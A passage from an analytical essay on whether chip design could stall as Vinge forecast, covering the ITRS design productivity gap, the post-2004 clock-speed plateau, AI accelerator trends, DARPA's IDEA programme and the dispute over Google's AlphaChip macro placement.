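This picture rests on the pessimistic assumption that productivity grows by 42% every three years. That is only about 12% a year, well below the 21% that SIA had reported as the historical rate. At 21%, the simpler calculation allows about 22% new logic in 2016. ITRS calculated that productivity would have to double with every generation, or grow by 26% a year, for designers to keep all the freedom they had in 2001. The design chapter set a steeper target for a ten-person team, from 1.2 million transistors per designer per year in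 2001 to 117 million in 2016. That is 36% a year, slightly faster than the growth in its cost model up to 2001.

The ITRS model quantifies Vinge's later idea that memory and other regular structures would stagnate last, but in the model logic keeps growing too. If a 2016 chip has 32 times as many transistors as a 2001 chip and 5% of it is logic, it still holds more logic than would have fitted on an entire 2001 chip.

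A chip full of memory would also be weaker evidence of a design stall than Vinge's list of symptoms suggests, because a shortage of power would produce much the same chip as a shortage of designers. ITRS found that memory would dominate the handheld device's chip by 2016 even if design effort were no constraint, because the device was limited to 0.1 watts. It assumed that about 10% of a logic block switches at any moment but only 0.4% of a memory block, so memory can fill the space without using much power.

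Designers can also make processors more regular by repeating the same unit. ITRS forecast that the number of cores, or complete processing units, in a microprocessor would double with each generation, while each core stayed at 20 to 25 million transistors. One reason was that engineers could reuse the design and verification of a single core. Another was power, which the next section covers. Google's first TPU used the same idea more than a decade later, with a grid of identical multipliers. A complicated chip can therefore improve in the way Vinge expected of memory on tasks that many identical units can share. Adding copies helps much less when a program's steps have to run one after another.

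### What narrowed the gap

Foster concluded that the industry "never felt the effects" of the gap. He based his explanation on trends in the 2012 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study, a survey of chip projects. The roadmaps and other writing of the period describe the main changes in how engineers worked, some of which began well before 1997.

Logic synthesis had already removed much manual work. According to Komatsu and Nomura, engineers described chips with mask patterns in the 1970s, circuit diagrams in the 1980s and text in the 1990s. The number of components on a chip grew about a hundredfold each decade, but an engineer can think about only so many circuits at once. Each new form of description therefore had to let one symbol or line stand for more components.

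For example, one line of RTL code can add two 64-bit numbers. A simple adder uses about five gates per bit, so the synthesis program turns that line into at least 320 gates. ITRS's starting figure of 4,000 gates a year already includes this gain, because its model begins with the arrival of RTL code.

As transistors shrank, signals began to spend more time in the wires than in the gates, so synthesis programs could no longer predict a circuit's speed without knowing where its gates would go. Engineers often learned only after layout that they had to start again. In 1997, SIA asked for tools that would handle logic, placement, routing and timing together within two process generations. This is roughly the change that ITRS dated to 2001 and credited with a 64% productivity gain.

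The tools themselves took a lot of work to develop. SIA reported that many chip companies were spending more on their own tools because the EDA industry could not keep up. Kahng argued in *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* that closing the design productivity gap required first closing a productivity gap in tool development, so that better tools reached designers sooner.

Reusing finished blocks, such as processor cores, gave the largest single gain in the cost model. Komatsu and Nomura mention the British company ARM, whose processor designs had become the usual choice for chips inside other products. SIA wanted the reused share of a chip to rise from 40% in 1997 to 90% in 2012.

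ITRS estimated that a reusable block takes two to five times as much effort to create as a block for a single chip, because it has to work in surroundings that its designers cannot foresee. If putting the block into a chip then takes half as much effort as designing a new one, a company has to use it four to ten times to recover the effort of creating it. Few companies need the same block that often, but a specialist can sell it to dozens of customers.

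The gain from reuse depends heavily on how much work it takes to fit the blocks together. If reused logic takes half the effort of new logic, raising its share from 40% to 90% makes a team only about 1.5 times as productive. If it takes no effort, the same change makes the team six times as productive. ITRS's figures for the gain conflict. In one model, reuse doubles a designer's output, while in the other, reusing small blocks alone raises it by 340%. The second figure probably also reflects other improvements of those years.

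Reuse matters for Vinge's argument because it reduces design work without automating it. People still design the processor cores that companies buy, but they design each core once for many chips, so new design work can grow much more slowly than the number of transistors. However, people still have to design new kinds of block, and a new architecture's improvements cannot be copied from an old one.

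Larger chips also needed much more verification. SIA estimated in 1997 that verification took between a third and a half of all design time, and said that the methods for digital chips were "just barely keeping up with complexity". One of those methods was emulation, in which engineers load the design into special hardware that behaves like the finished chip. Suppose a software simulator runs 100 clock ticks a second and an emulator runs a million. A test that needs a billion ticks, about as many as a modern processor runs in a third of a second, takes the simulator nearly four months and the emulator 17 minutes.

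Formal verification also saved work, because once a program had proved that a netlist matched the RTL code, engineers did not have to repeat all their simulations on the gates. In 1997 such proofs worked only for fairly small problems, but the need was so great that companies often put research prototypes straight into use. The software that ITRS expected in 2003 would divide a design into blocks, run suitable verification tools on each and track how much of the code they had covered. It would have organised the work automatically, but people would still have had to write the specification.

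Companies also hired more people, especially for verification. By 2001 microprocessor projects had twice as many verification engineers as design engineers, according to ITRS. Adding people brings diminishing returns because coordination gets harder. A team of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, and a team of 300 has 44,850. Reuse eased this problem too, because the people who design a purchased block work for another company and the buyer's engineers mainly need to know how to connect it. More people could therefore contribute to one chip than the 250 to 300 in SIA's range.

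### Closed, or paid for?

Some of these changes saved effort, but larger teams only added cost. Companies may therefore have paid for much of the gap instead of closing it. Collett (2010) reported in *The rise and fall of productivity* that designers' output was still rising in absolute terms but falling relative to the complexity of their chips, and that the fall had recently become steeper. Design teams had been growing steadily as a result. Ron Collett ran Numetrics, a company that measured design productivity for chipmakers, so he had data and a reason to draw attention to the problem.

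By then, the industry worried less about being unable to design the chips at all. McGrath (2006), in *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP*, reported a talk by John Chilton, a senior vice president at the EDA company Synopsys. Chilton heard fewer complaints that chips would not work or would not be fast enough. The main issue had become the time and resources needed to finish them.

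ITRS's later estimates look more favourable, but Collett's evidence carries more weight on this point because he had been measuring productivity for more than ten years. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (ITRS, 2009) estimates hardware design cost at $15.7 million, almost the same as the $15 million of 2001. If the effort had grown by 30% a year, as SIA's figures implied, it would have risen about eightfold in those eight years. But the estimate comes from a cost model, which depends on how much its makers think each new tool helps, and the same edition describes rapidly growing verification teams and test costs.

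Foster explained why the gap had not held the industry back, and Collett described what it took to keep going. Their accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that tools and reuse closed much of the gap and companies spent more to cover the rest. The gap raised companies' costs but did not bring them to a halt.

Some design work also moved from custom chips to software and reconfigurable chips. According to ITRS in 2001, software already made up 80% of the cost of developing embedded systems, the computers inside other products. A company that could not afford a new chip could write a program for an existing one or use an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip that does not need new masks for each design. Komatsu and Nomura noted that FPGAs were becoming competitive for small production runs, though they were slower and used more power than custom chips. These companies still got working products,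 but not the better performance that new circuits could have given them.

High design costs favour companies that sell many chips. A $15 million design adds $15 to the price of each chip if the company sells a million. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip now costs $400 million or more to design. At $400 million, the company would have to sell about 27 million chips to add only $15 to the price of each. Progress can therefore continue in phones and data centres while makers of specialised equipment stay with older technology or standard parts.

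The small number of companies that still manufacture at the leading edge is weaker evidence that the design gap hurt the industry, because factories also became far more expensive. Intel built its first for less than $5 million in 1970, and Spencer expected a new one to cost about $2 billion in 2000. He predicted that a single factory would make all the world's chips by 2050. Companies that gave up manufacturing could keep designing chips and pay someone else to make them, so the fall in the number of manufacturers may have little to do with design.

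How long the industry can keep paying for more design engineers depends on its sales. In Komatsu and Nomura's figures, semiconductor output grew by an average of 17% a year. If manufacturing improves by 40% a year and design productivity by 20%, the design effort per chip also grows by about 17% a year. The industry could then hire the extra engineers without spending a larger share of its income on them, provided that their pay and the number of new designs stayed the same. With SIA's rates of 58% and 21%, the effort would grow by 30% a year, much faster than sales.

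Sales cannot grow at such rates forever. Spencer calculated that at 20% a year, chip sales would equal the gross domestic product of the United States by 2019, and predicted that growth would slow before then. If design effort kept growing after sales growth slowed, new designs would eventually cost more than customers were willing to pay. A stall caused by too little design automation could therefore look like a shortage of money.

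Foster thought verification was a more serious threat than the original gap. He believed verification effort was growing at a double exponential rate while chips grew only at the rate of Moore's law, so the methods that had kept design productivity up would not be enough. The number of states a circuit can be in grows in a similar way. A circuit with 10 bits of storage has 1,024 possible states, one with 20 bits has about a million, and one with 40 bits has about a trillion. If the number of bits doubles every few years, the number of states is squared each time.

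The hours engineers spend on verification cannot have grown that fast, or no large chip would have been finished. In Siemens EDA's 2026 survey, verification's share of project time was still close to the top of SIA's 1997 range. Engineers have kept the work manageable by testing a smaller and smaller fraction of the possible states and choosing those tests more carefully. If their methods fall behind, the first result will probably be more chips that come back from the factory with faults, and more money spent fixing them.

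## Which hardware gains levelled off after 2004, and why

Chip companies coped with the productivity gap by spending more on design. But at about the time Vinge had named, processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades, almost stopped increasing. This is the closest hardware has come to the halt he described. If a lack of design automation caused the slowdown, his forecast was partly right.

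### The clock-speed plateau

Clock speeds rose about 200-fold between Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 and its Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, according to *CPU DB* (Danowitz and colleagues, 2012), an analysis of 790 processors. In 2003 a Pentium 4 reached 3.2 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.2 billion ticks a second, and no desktop processor has since doubled that speed.

The industry had expected clocks to keep rising. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, gives the forecasts that ITRS made in 2001 for high-performance processors and their transistors:

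| Year | Clock speed (GHz) | Supply voltage (V) | Threshold voltage (V) | Leakage (microamps per micrometre of transistor width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 3 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 10 |

The forecast was nearly right for 2004 but far too high for later years. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used the next year's update of it in a chart of exponential progress. The source note, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, shows that all his data for 2001 to 2016 came from the roadmap.

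Gains slowed most for programs whose steps run one after another. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that performance on a standard test made up of such programs grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plots 9,161 results from a newer version of the test and finds that scores were still rising between 2017 and 2024. The rise roughly followed a straight line, so each year's gain was a smaller percentage than the last.

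### Leakage, voltage and heat

Dennard scaling kept chips cool only if the supply voltage fell as fast as the transistors shrank. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) describes an NVIDIA test chip that ran at 0.15 to 1.76 GHz on supplies of 0.46 to 1.05 volts. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers therefore have to lower the threshold too.

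A transistor never turns off completely. A small current leaks through, and it grows exponentially as the threshold voltage falls. In the roadmap's figures, the threshold drops by 0.07 volts from 2001 to 2004 and again from 2004 to 2007, and each time the leakage grows tenfold. Thermodynamics sets a limit here that redesigning the circuit does not change. At room temperature, each tenfold cut in leakage requires raising the threshold by at least about 0.06 volts, because heat alone gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier.

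At the leakage rate forecast for 2007, a chip with 300 million transistors, each a tenth of a micrometre wide, would waste about 10 watts at room temperature if half of them were off. Kahng notes that leakage is 15 to 40 times higher at processors' operating temperatures, which brings the waste to at least 150 watts. A fan can remove about 50 watts per square centimetre, or 155 watts from the roadmap's largest processor, so leakage alone would take up nearly all of the cooling capacity.

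Engineers could reduce leakage by using fast, leaky transistors only where they needed them, but they could not keep lowering the voltage on schedule. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* sets out what this did to each new generation:

1. Under Dennard scaling, a chip could switch 2.8 times as many transistors for the same energy.
2. It had twice as many transistors, so the clock could run 1.4 times as fast on the same power.
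3. Later, the energy per switch fell only by a factor of two.
4. Twice as many transistors used up the whole saving, and the clock had to stay where it was.

Voltage had been falling too slowly for some time. Danowitz and colleagues found that between the 500- and 130-nanometre generations, it fell roughly with the square root of transistor size. This cut energy by a factor of only about two per generation, yet clock speeds rose faster than ever in those years because companies let their chips run hotter. Power per unit of area grew 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. Once processors reached the limit of affordable cooling, companies could no longer raise clock speeds by letting chips run hotter.

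### Could better design have kept clocks rising?

There is a case for blaming design for the levelling-off in clock speeds, because much of the earlier growth came from design. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors would have run at about 500 megahertz in 2012 if clock speeds had risen only as fast as the speed of logic gates. Most of the additional speed came from pipelining, which splits the work on each instruction into stages, as on an assembly line, so that less has to happen in each clock cycle. Pipelines grew from two stages in the 80386 to more than 30 in the last Pentium 4 design. Kahng attributes a factor of 1.4 in each doubling of clock speed to faster transistors and another 1.4 to fewer gates per stage.

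Designers had also kept power down, for example by stopping the clock in idle parts of the chip. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that these savings grew to about a factor of eight and then stopped growing. Good design may therefore have hidden the problem with voltage for years, until designers ran out of new ways to save power.

This is a fair account of what happened, but more design work would not have kept the old trend going for long. Kahng measures the length of a clock tick in gate delays, the time a simple gate takes to drive four copies of itself. The practical minimum for a processor core was about 14 to 16 of these delays, including the two or three that each stage spends storing its result for the next. No clock could tick faster than once every six to eight delays. If perfect design tools had taken processors from 16 delays to eight, clock speeds would have doubled once, which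 was two years of progress at the old rate.

Further power savings would not have kept clock speeds rising for long. If designers had cut power by another factor of eight, as much as they had in the previous twenty years, clock speed could have doubled at most three more times at a constant voltage, or six years of growth at the old rate. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to clock speed, power grows with the cube of the speed, and the factor of eight allows only one doubling. Better cooling has the same limit, since eight times the power would again only double the clock speed.

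Designers' later choices also indicate that clock speeds levelled off because of a physical limit rather than a shortage of design skill. Gates kept getting faster after 2005, and engineers knew how to build processors with very short clock cycles. They went back to longer pipeline stages, which do more work per cycle, because these use less energy.

Whether a failure to automate design contributed to the plateau depends partly on what Vinge meant by "design work". If he included inventing a new kind of switch that works at lower voltages, then the failure to automate that research did contribute. But better EDA tools would not have helped, because they only arrange transistors that have already been invented.

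### How performance kept growing

Moore's law continued after Dennard scaling ended, although sustaining it took more and more research effort. Designers had to find ways to use the extra transistors without a faster clock.

Chipmakers began by putting several cores on each chip. According to Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that Danowitz and colleagues' data support, a core's performance grows only with the square root of its complexity. Doubling the transistors in one core makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while two copies of the old core can do twice the work if the program divides neatly. Two cores can also save power, since at half the clock speed and 80% of the voltage they do the same work as one for 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 64% of the power.

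Graphics processors and other accelerators improve on ordinary processors by using less energy on overhead. Dally estimates that an ordinary high-performance processor uses about 250 picojoules to execute an instruction, of which a 16-bit addition itself takes only 0.032 picojoules. An accelerator can spread the overhead of one instruction over hundreds of operations, so it can do far more work without a fast clock. Google's first TPU, for example, had less than a quarter of the clock speed of a 2003 Pentium 4.

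Shorter numbers save energy too. In a 45-nanometre process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. With arithmetic using so little, most of the energy goes to moving data. Reading one 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules, as much as about 170 of the 32-bit multiplications.

This is why AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes as vertical stacks of memory chips with very wide data paths. The stacks sit next to the processor in the same package, so data travels a shorter distance. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, Blackwell Ultra.

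Packaging also makes more room for arithmetic circuits. Rubin has two processor dies, each about as large as a factory can print in one piece, and SemiAnalysis explains that NVIDIA moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate small dies beside them. Memory and packaging now make up most of the cost of AI chip components. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that HBM accounted for 63% of spending on these components at the end of 2025, packaging for 15% and the processor dies for about 13%.

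### The burden moves to design

Design now has to supply a larger share of the gains than it did before the plateau. Danowitz and colleagues rescaled old processors to a common manufacturing process and found that process technology and design had contributed about equally to performance since the 1980s. Process technology contributed a much smaller share of the gains in NVIDIA's GPUs. In his 2023 talk, Dally divided their thousandfold gain over ten years, or about ten doublings, into four doublings from shorter numbers, 3.6 from complex instructions, one from sparsity and 1.3 from process technology.

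His 2024 estimate, shown in the first section's table, includes one more generation of GPUs, which adds a factor of about five. Most of that came from shortening numbers again, to 4 bits (a factor of 2), and using more silicon by adding a second die (another factor of 2). Process technology contributed a factor of 1.2, and complex instructions and sparsity added nothing further.

Shorter number formats cannot provide many more doublings. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) concludes that most of the easy gains are gone, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Rubin can store a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, as 3-bit codes that each point to one of eight values in a table. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Rubin still multiplies those values as 8-bit numbers, so the new format reduces memory use and data movement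 but not computation.

A stall in chip design would therefore do more damage today than in 1993. Shrinking transistors used to make an existing design faster almost automatically. Now further gains require new architectures, and companies have already used some of the best ideas.

### Current trends in AI chips

So far there is little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI has measured the following trends:

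| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per chip, 16-bit numbers only | 36% | Up to 2024 |
| Operations per second per chip, overall | 60% | Since 2015 |
| Performance per dollar | 49% | 2023–2025 |
| Operations per second per watt | 40% | Up to 2024 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 19% | 2010–2023 |

Comparing the first two rows gives only a rough estimate of how much shorter number formats have contributed, because the rows cover different periods. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the 36% annual gain to more transistors, better manufacturing and specialised design, and says that new number formats and matrix circuits added further gains. Since 1.6 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.18, these further gains were about 18% a year.

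The figure for performance per dollar does not depend on shorter number formats in the same way, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A chip that halves the bits and doubles the operations therefore shows no improvement. The growth rate is uncertain, with a range of 36% to 66%. By the same measure, NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price.

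The energy efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware has probably grown by 30% to 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the higher figure. The group's 2026 overview repeats it but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, equivalent to 29% a year. NVIDIA's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 (2020), an average increase of about 32% a year.

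One recent generation of NVIDIA chips fell short of this trend, but the next returned to it. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026), a blog post citing figures from SemiAnalysis, compares generations using 8-bit numbers for each. Operations per watt rose 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, which is 21% and then 35% a year with about two years between generations.

If design were the bottleneck, memory should have kept improving for longer than processors, because its structure is so regular. But in AI chips, memory has improved more slowly. Its capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years, while processing speed doubled every 2.3 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). A shortage of designers would not explain this difference. It is more likely due to physical limits on memory cells and on how many wires can connect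 a memory chip to a processor.

Companies have made up for slow memory partly by buying more of it. Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached about 70 million terabytes a second and is growing 4.1-fold a year. Most of that growth comes from the increase in the number of chips.

### Which curve counts as hardware

Vinge forecast that hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Clock speed did, but almost every other measure of performance kept improving. Sandberg's 1998 suggestion that companies might turn to many processors in parallel was closer to what happened.

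Vinge's argument also depended more on total operations than on clock speed. He wanted to know when computers would match the brain, and estimates of the brain's power count the operations of billions of neurons working at once. Each neuron is very slow compared with a transistor. If machines can divide the work of thinking in a similar way, a plateau in clock speed does little to delay them. The plateau would delay them much more if intelligence required long chains of steps, each depending on the one before.

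Even the measures that are still rising do so at very different rates. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Rubin shows a similar difference. Ibarra and colleagues calculate from measurements by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computers, that Rubin produces about two to four times as much text per megawatt as the GB300 at most of the speeds at which it can serve users. This output depends on memory bandwidth and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

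Hardware progress comes in steps, so a forecast that it will halt has to specify a time span as well as a measure. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which could have been mistaken for the start of a halt. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

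## Machine learning for single steps of chip design, 2018–2024

As smaller transistors contributed less to hardware progress, slow and expensive design work mattered more. In 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started Intelligent Design of Electronic Assets (IDEA), a programme to automate a large part of this work. It aimed for software that could turn a circuit description into a finished layout within 24 hours, with no human involved. Over the next six years, universities, Google, NVIDIA and the EDA companies applied machine learning to individual steps of chip design. Their results are early evidence on how much of an engineer's judgement software can replace.

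### A layout in 24 hours

DARPA's worry was much the same as the chip industry's in 1997. DARPA's *Research Teams Selected to Lower Barriers to Modern System-on-Chip Design Announced* (2018) says that the large teams needed for complex chips had pushed up costs until only big multinational companies could compete. The Defense Department had no such teams, and according to DARPA's *IDEA*, its hardware took two to three times as long to design as commercial hardware. Andreas Olofsson, who ran the programme, traced its aim to Gordon Moore. Moore's 1965 paper had suggested that automated procedures might one day turn a logic diagram into hardware "without any special engineering", according to Tech Design Forum's *Remember the design gap?*.

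The 24-hour goal covered only physical design and left the specification, RTL code and verification to people. A companion programme addressed some of that work by funding a library of free, verified blocks that designers could reuse.

The best-known result of IDEA is OpenROAD, a set of open-source layout tools. UC San Diego (2018) announced that it would lead the project with $11.3 million from DARPA over four years. In a project poster, UC San Diego added a third condition to the 24-hour limit and the absence of people: the chips should lose nothing in power, performance or area. The team planned to split each layout into many small problems, search for solutions in parallel and use machine learning to predict which attempts would succeed. The obstacles it listed were that training data was scarce and expensive and that humans were in the loop "for good reasons".

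OpenROAD became a working tool. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) used it to take circuits from RTL code to routed wires. A script can run the whole sequence, often in well under a day for a small design, so OpenROAD largely met the first two conditions for such designs.

It did not meet the third. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, researchers at UC San Diego compared RePlAce, OpenROAD's placement program, with a commercial placer from Cadence. Each program positioned the large blocks in nine test cases, and Cadence's tools did all the remaining steps. The RePlAce layouts needed 9% to 26% more wire, and their power use ranged from 1% lower to 7% higher.

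A complete open-source flow can lose much more. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) describes how engineers at ETH Zurich used OpenROAD and the open synthesis tool Yosys to design a processor that runs Linux. They improved the tools and the scripts that control them, which made the design 2.3 times as fast as the standard flow's version and reduced its logic area by a factor of 1.6. So software could finish a layout without help, but experts could still make it far better.

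### How AlphaChip places large blocks

Kahng (2024) sorts machine learning for physical design into prediction, optimisation and generation. The most famous attempt at optimisation is a Google system, later named AlphaChip, that places macros (large ready-made blocks such as memories). Macro placement affects the length of nearly every wire on the chip, and engineers often spent weeks improving it.

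AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices, receives a score and adjusts itself so that high-scoring choices become more likely. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. A partitioning program groups millions of gates into a few thousand clusters, and the system divides the chip's area into a grid, typically of about 30 rows and 30 columns.
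2. The *state* is the layout so far. A neural network receives a description of the netlist, the macro to place next and a map of the grid cells where it would fit.
3. The *action* is the choice of one grid cell for that macro. The system starts with the largest macros, since they are the hardest to fit in later.
4. After the last macro, a simpler program places the clusters of gates. It treats wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
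5. The *reward* is zero at every step except the last, when the system scores the whole layout.

The score has to be quick to compute. A commercial tool can take a day to work out a layout's real speed and power, and reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations would take 114 years one after another. Google therefore used a proxy cost, which its released code calculates as follows (with the weights that Google's engineers recommended):

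cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

The reward is the negative of this cost. For each group of connected points, the system estimates wire length as the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains them. If three points lie at (2, 3), (10, 5) and (6, 9), the estimate is 8 + 6 = 14. Density measures how full the fullest tenth of the grid cells are, and congestion measures how many wires need the same space in the most crowded places. The 2020 version set a fixed limit on density instead of including it in the cost.

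AlphaChip's main novelty was pre-training. Older placement programs start from scratch on each chip, but Google first trained its network on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then adapted it to a new block. On Ariane, an open-source processor with 133 macros, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result the pre-trained one reached in six.

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that its method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. The main results covered five blocks of a TPU. Google also used layouts from the method, later named AlphaChip, in products. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium and seven in Google's Axion processor.

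### The dispute over AlphaChip

The first objections came from another group of Google engineers, whose paper argued that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, gave better results. Simulated annealing starts with any layout and changes it at random. It keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck, though less often as it runs. Google declined to publish the paper in early 2022, after an internal committee found that its experiments did not support its conclusions. Inquirer's *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022) reported that Google had fired a senior engineering manager who disputed the *Nature* research, after its authors accused him of harassing behaviour. He sued for wrongful dismissal and alleged that the research was fraudulent, which its authors deny.

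Google released code for the method in January 2022, but provided parts of it only as compiled programs without source code. Andrew Kahng's group at UC San Diego reverse-engineered two of these parts and tested the system on public designs. Kahng had reviewed the *Nature* paper and written a favourable commentary on it. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues placed the macros of three processor designs with several methods and finished every layout with the same commercial tools. The designs had 133 to 324 macros, and each was laid out in both a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process.

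Simulated annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five, while Google's method had better overall timing in four. Human experts did better than Google's method on the two larger designs. On one of these, Cadence's commercial placer used 41% less wire.

The researchers also found that the proxy cost was a poor guide to the finished chip. They ranked 15 layouts by proxy cost and by each final measure, then scored how closely the rankings matched, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. The score was 0.26 for wire length and only 0.05 for power. A score of 0.05 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost also used less power in about 52% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison left out layouts with a high proxy cost, so the proxy may still have helped AlphaChip avoid bad layouts.

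In September 2023, *Nature* told readers in a note on the paper that its performance claims were in question. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that the journal withdrew Kahng's commentary the next day because he had changed his mind about the work. *Nature* then reviewed the paper a second time and sided with Google. According to Goldie and colleagues, an editor wrote that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Google released a pre-trained network in August 2024, and in September the journal removed the note and published an addendum by the authors.

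Igor Markov, an expert on placement, compared the internal Google study with the San Diego one in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and found that they agreed. He objected that the original paper's six-hour figure left out pre-training, that five blocks were too few for such variable results, and that the proxy cost did not measure timing, which the paper claimed to improve. He also suspected that some of the test blocks resembled the training blocks. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and Goldie and colleagues say that he had helped write the internal Google study and did not disclose this.

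Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego researchers had not tested Google's method properly. The researchers had skipped pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging a Go program that had not been trained on any games. They had also used 26 processes to generate practice layouts instead of 512, stopped training too early, and tested the method on designs for old manufacturing technologies. Markov had already answered the point about pre-training. He noted that Google had stated in its own instructions that pre-training was unnecessary for reproducing the results. He also noted that in a later Google study, pre-training on a variety of blocks had saved time without improving quality.

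Cheng and colleagues then repeated their experiments with Google's pre-trained network. They used 256 processes, trained for twice as long as Google's instructions suggested and added 7-nanometre designs. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the 45-nanometre process were:

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Latest signal (picoseconds late) | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
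| AlphaChip without pre-training | 1.06 | 47.8 | 4,822 | 205 | 57 hours |
| AlphaChip with pre-training | 0.97 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 230 | 64 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 230 | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.15 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 191 | 19 minutes |
| Cadence's placer | 1.02 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 144 | 20 minutes |
| Human expert | 1.26 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 97 | Under 12 hours |

Pre-training mattered, as Google had claimed. It shortened the wires by 31% on this design and let AlphaChip place a 532-macro design on which training from scratch had failed, but it did not make AlphaChip the best method. The table also shows that the proxy cost can be misleading, because the human expert's layout had the worst proxy cost but the best timing.

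BlackParrot is one of AlphaChip's weaker cases, but across all nine combinations of design and process, AlphaChip had better overall timing than simulated annealing in six and longer wires in seven. At the researchers' estimated cloud prices, placing BlackParrot would cost about $2,100 with AlphaChip and $36 with simulated annealing. Both sums are trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip, so the quality of the layout matters much more.

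The two sides still disagree about how well AlphaChip performs on Google's own chips. In a 2020 blind test, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Nobody outside Google can check this result, because the blocks are secret and the tools' licences forbid published comparisons. Patrick Madden, another critic, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running AlphaChip on public benchmarks. Google's researchers reply that no public designs exist for the newest processes. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction as of November 2025.

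Both sets of results could be correct. Successive TPUs probably contain similar blocks, so a network trained on earlier TPUs would have an advantage that it lacks on an unfamiliar processor. Markov himself suggested that the method might help with repeated revisions of one design. The use of AlphaChip in TPUs shows that its layouts were good enough for production, but not that other tools would have done worse. On the public evidence, AlphaChip was not a general advance over existing software.

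Who is right matters little to whether chip design could stall, because software could already do most of the work of placement before AlphaChip. Cadence's placer arranged BlackParrot in 20 minutes and used less wire than the human expert, although the expert's layout had better timing. A better placement program would improve chips somewhat, but it would not remove the work that occupies most engineers.

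### Adders and tool settings

Machine learning had a clearer success with a much smaller circuit, the adder. An adder has to work out the carry into each digit, which depends on all the digits to its right. The simplest adder passes the carry along one digit at a time, so a 64-bit addition can take 64 steps. A parallel prefix adder combines the carries of neighbouring groups in a tree. It can add 64-bit numbers in six levels, since 2⁶ = 64, but it needs more gates. Designers can choose from a vast number of trees between these extremes, each with its own balance of size and speed.

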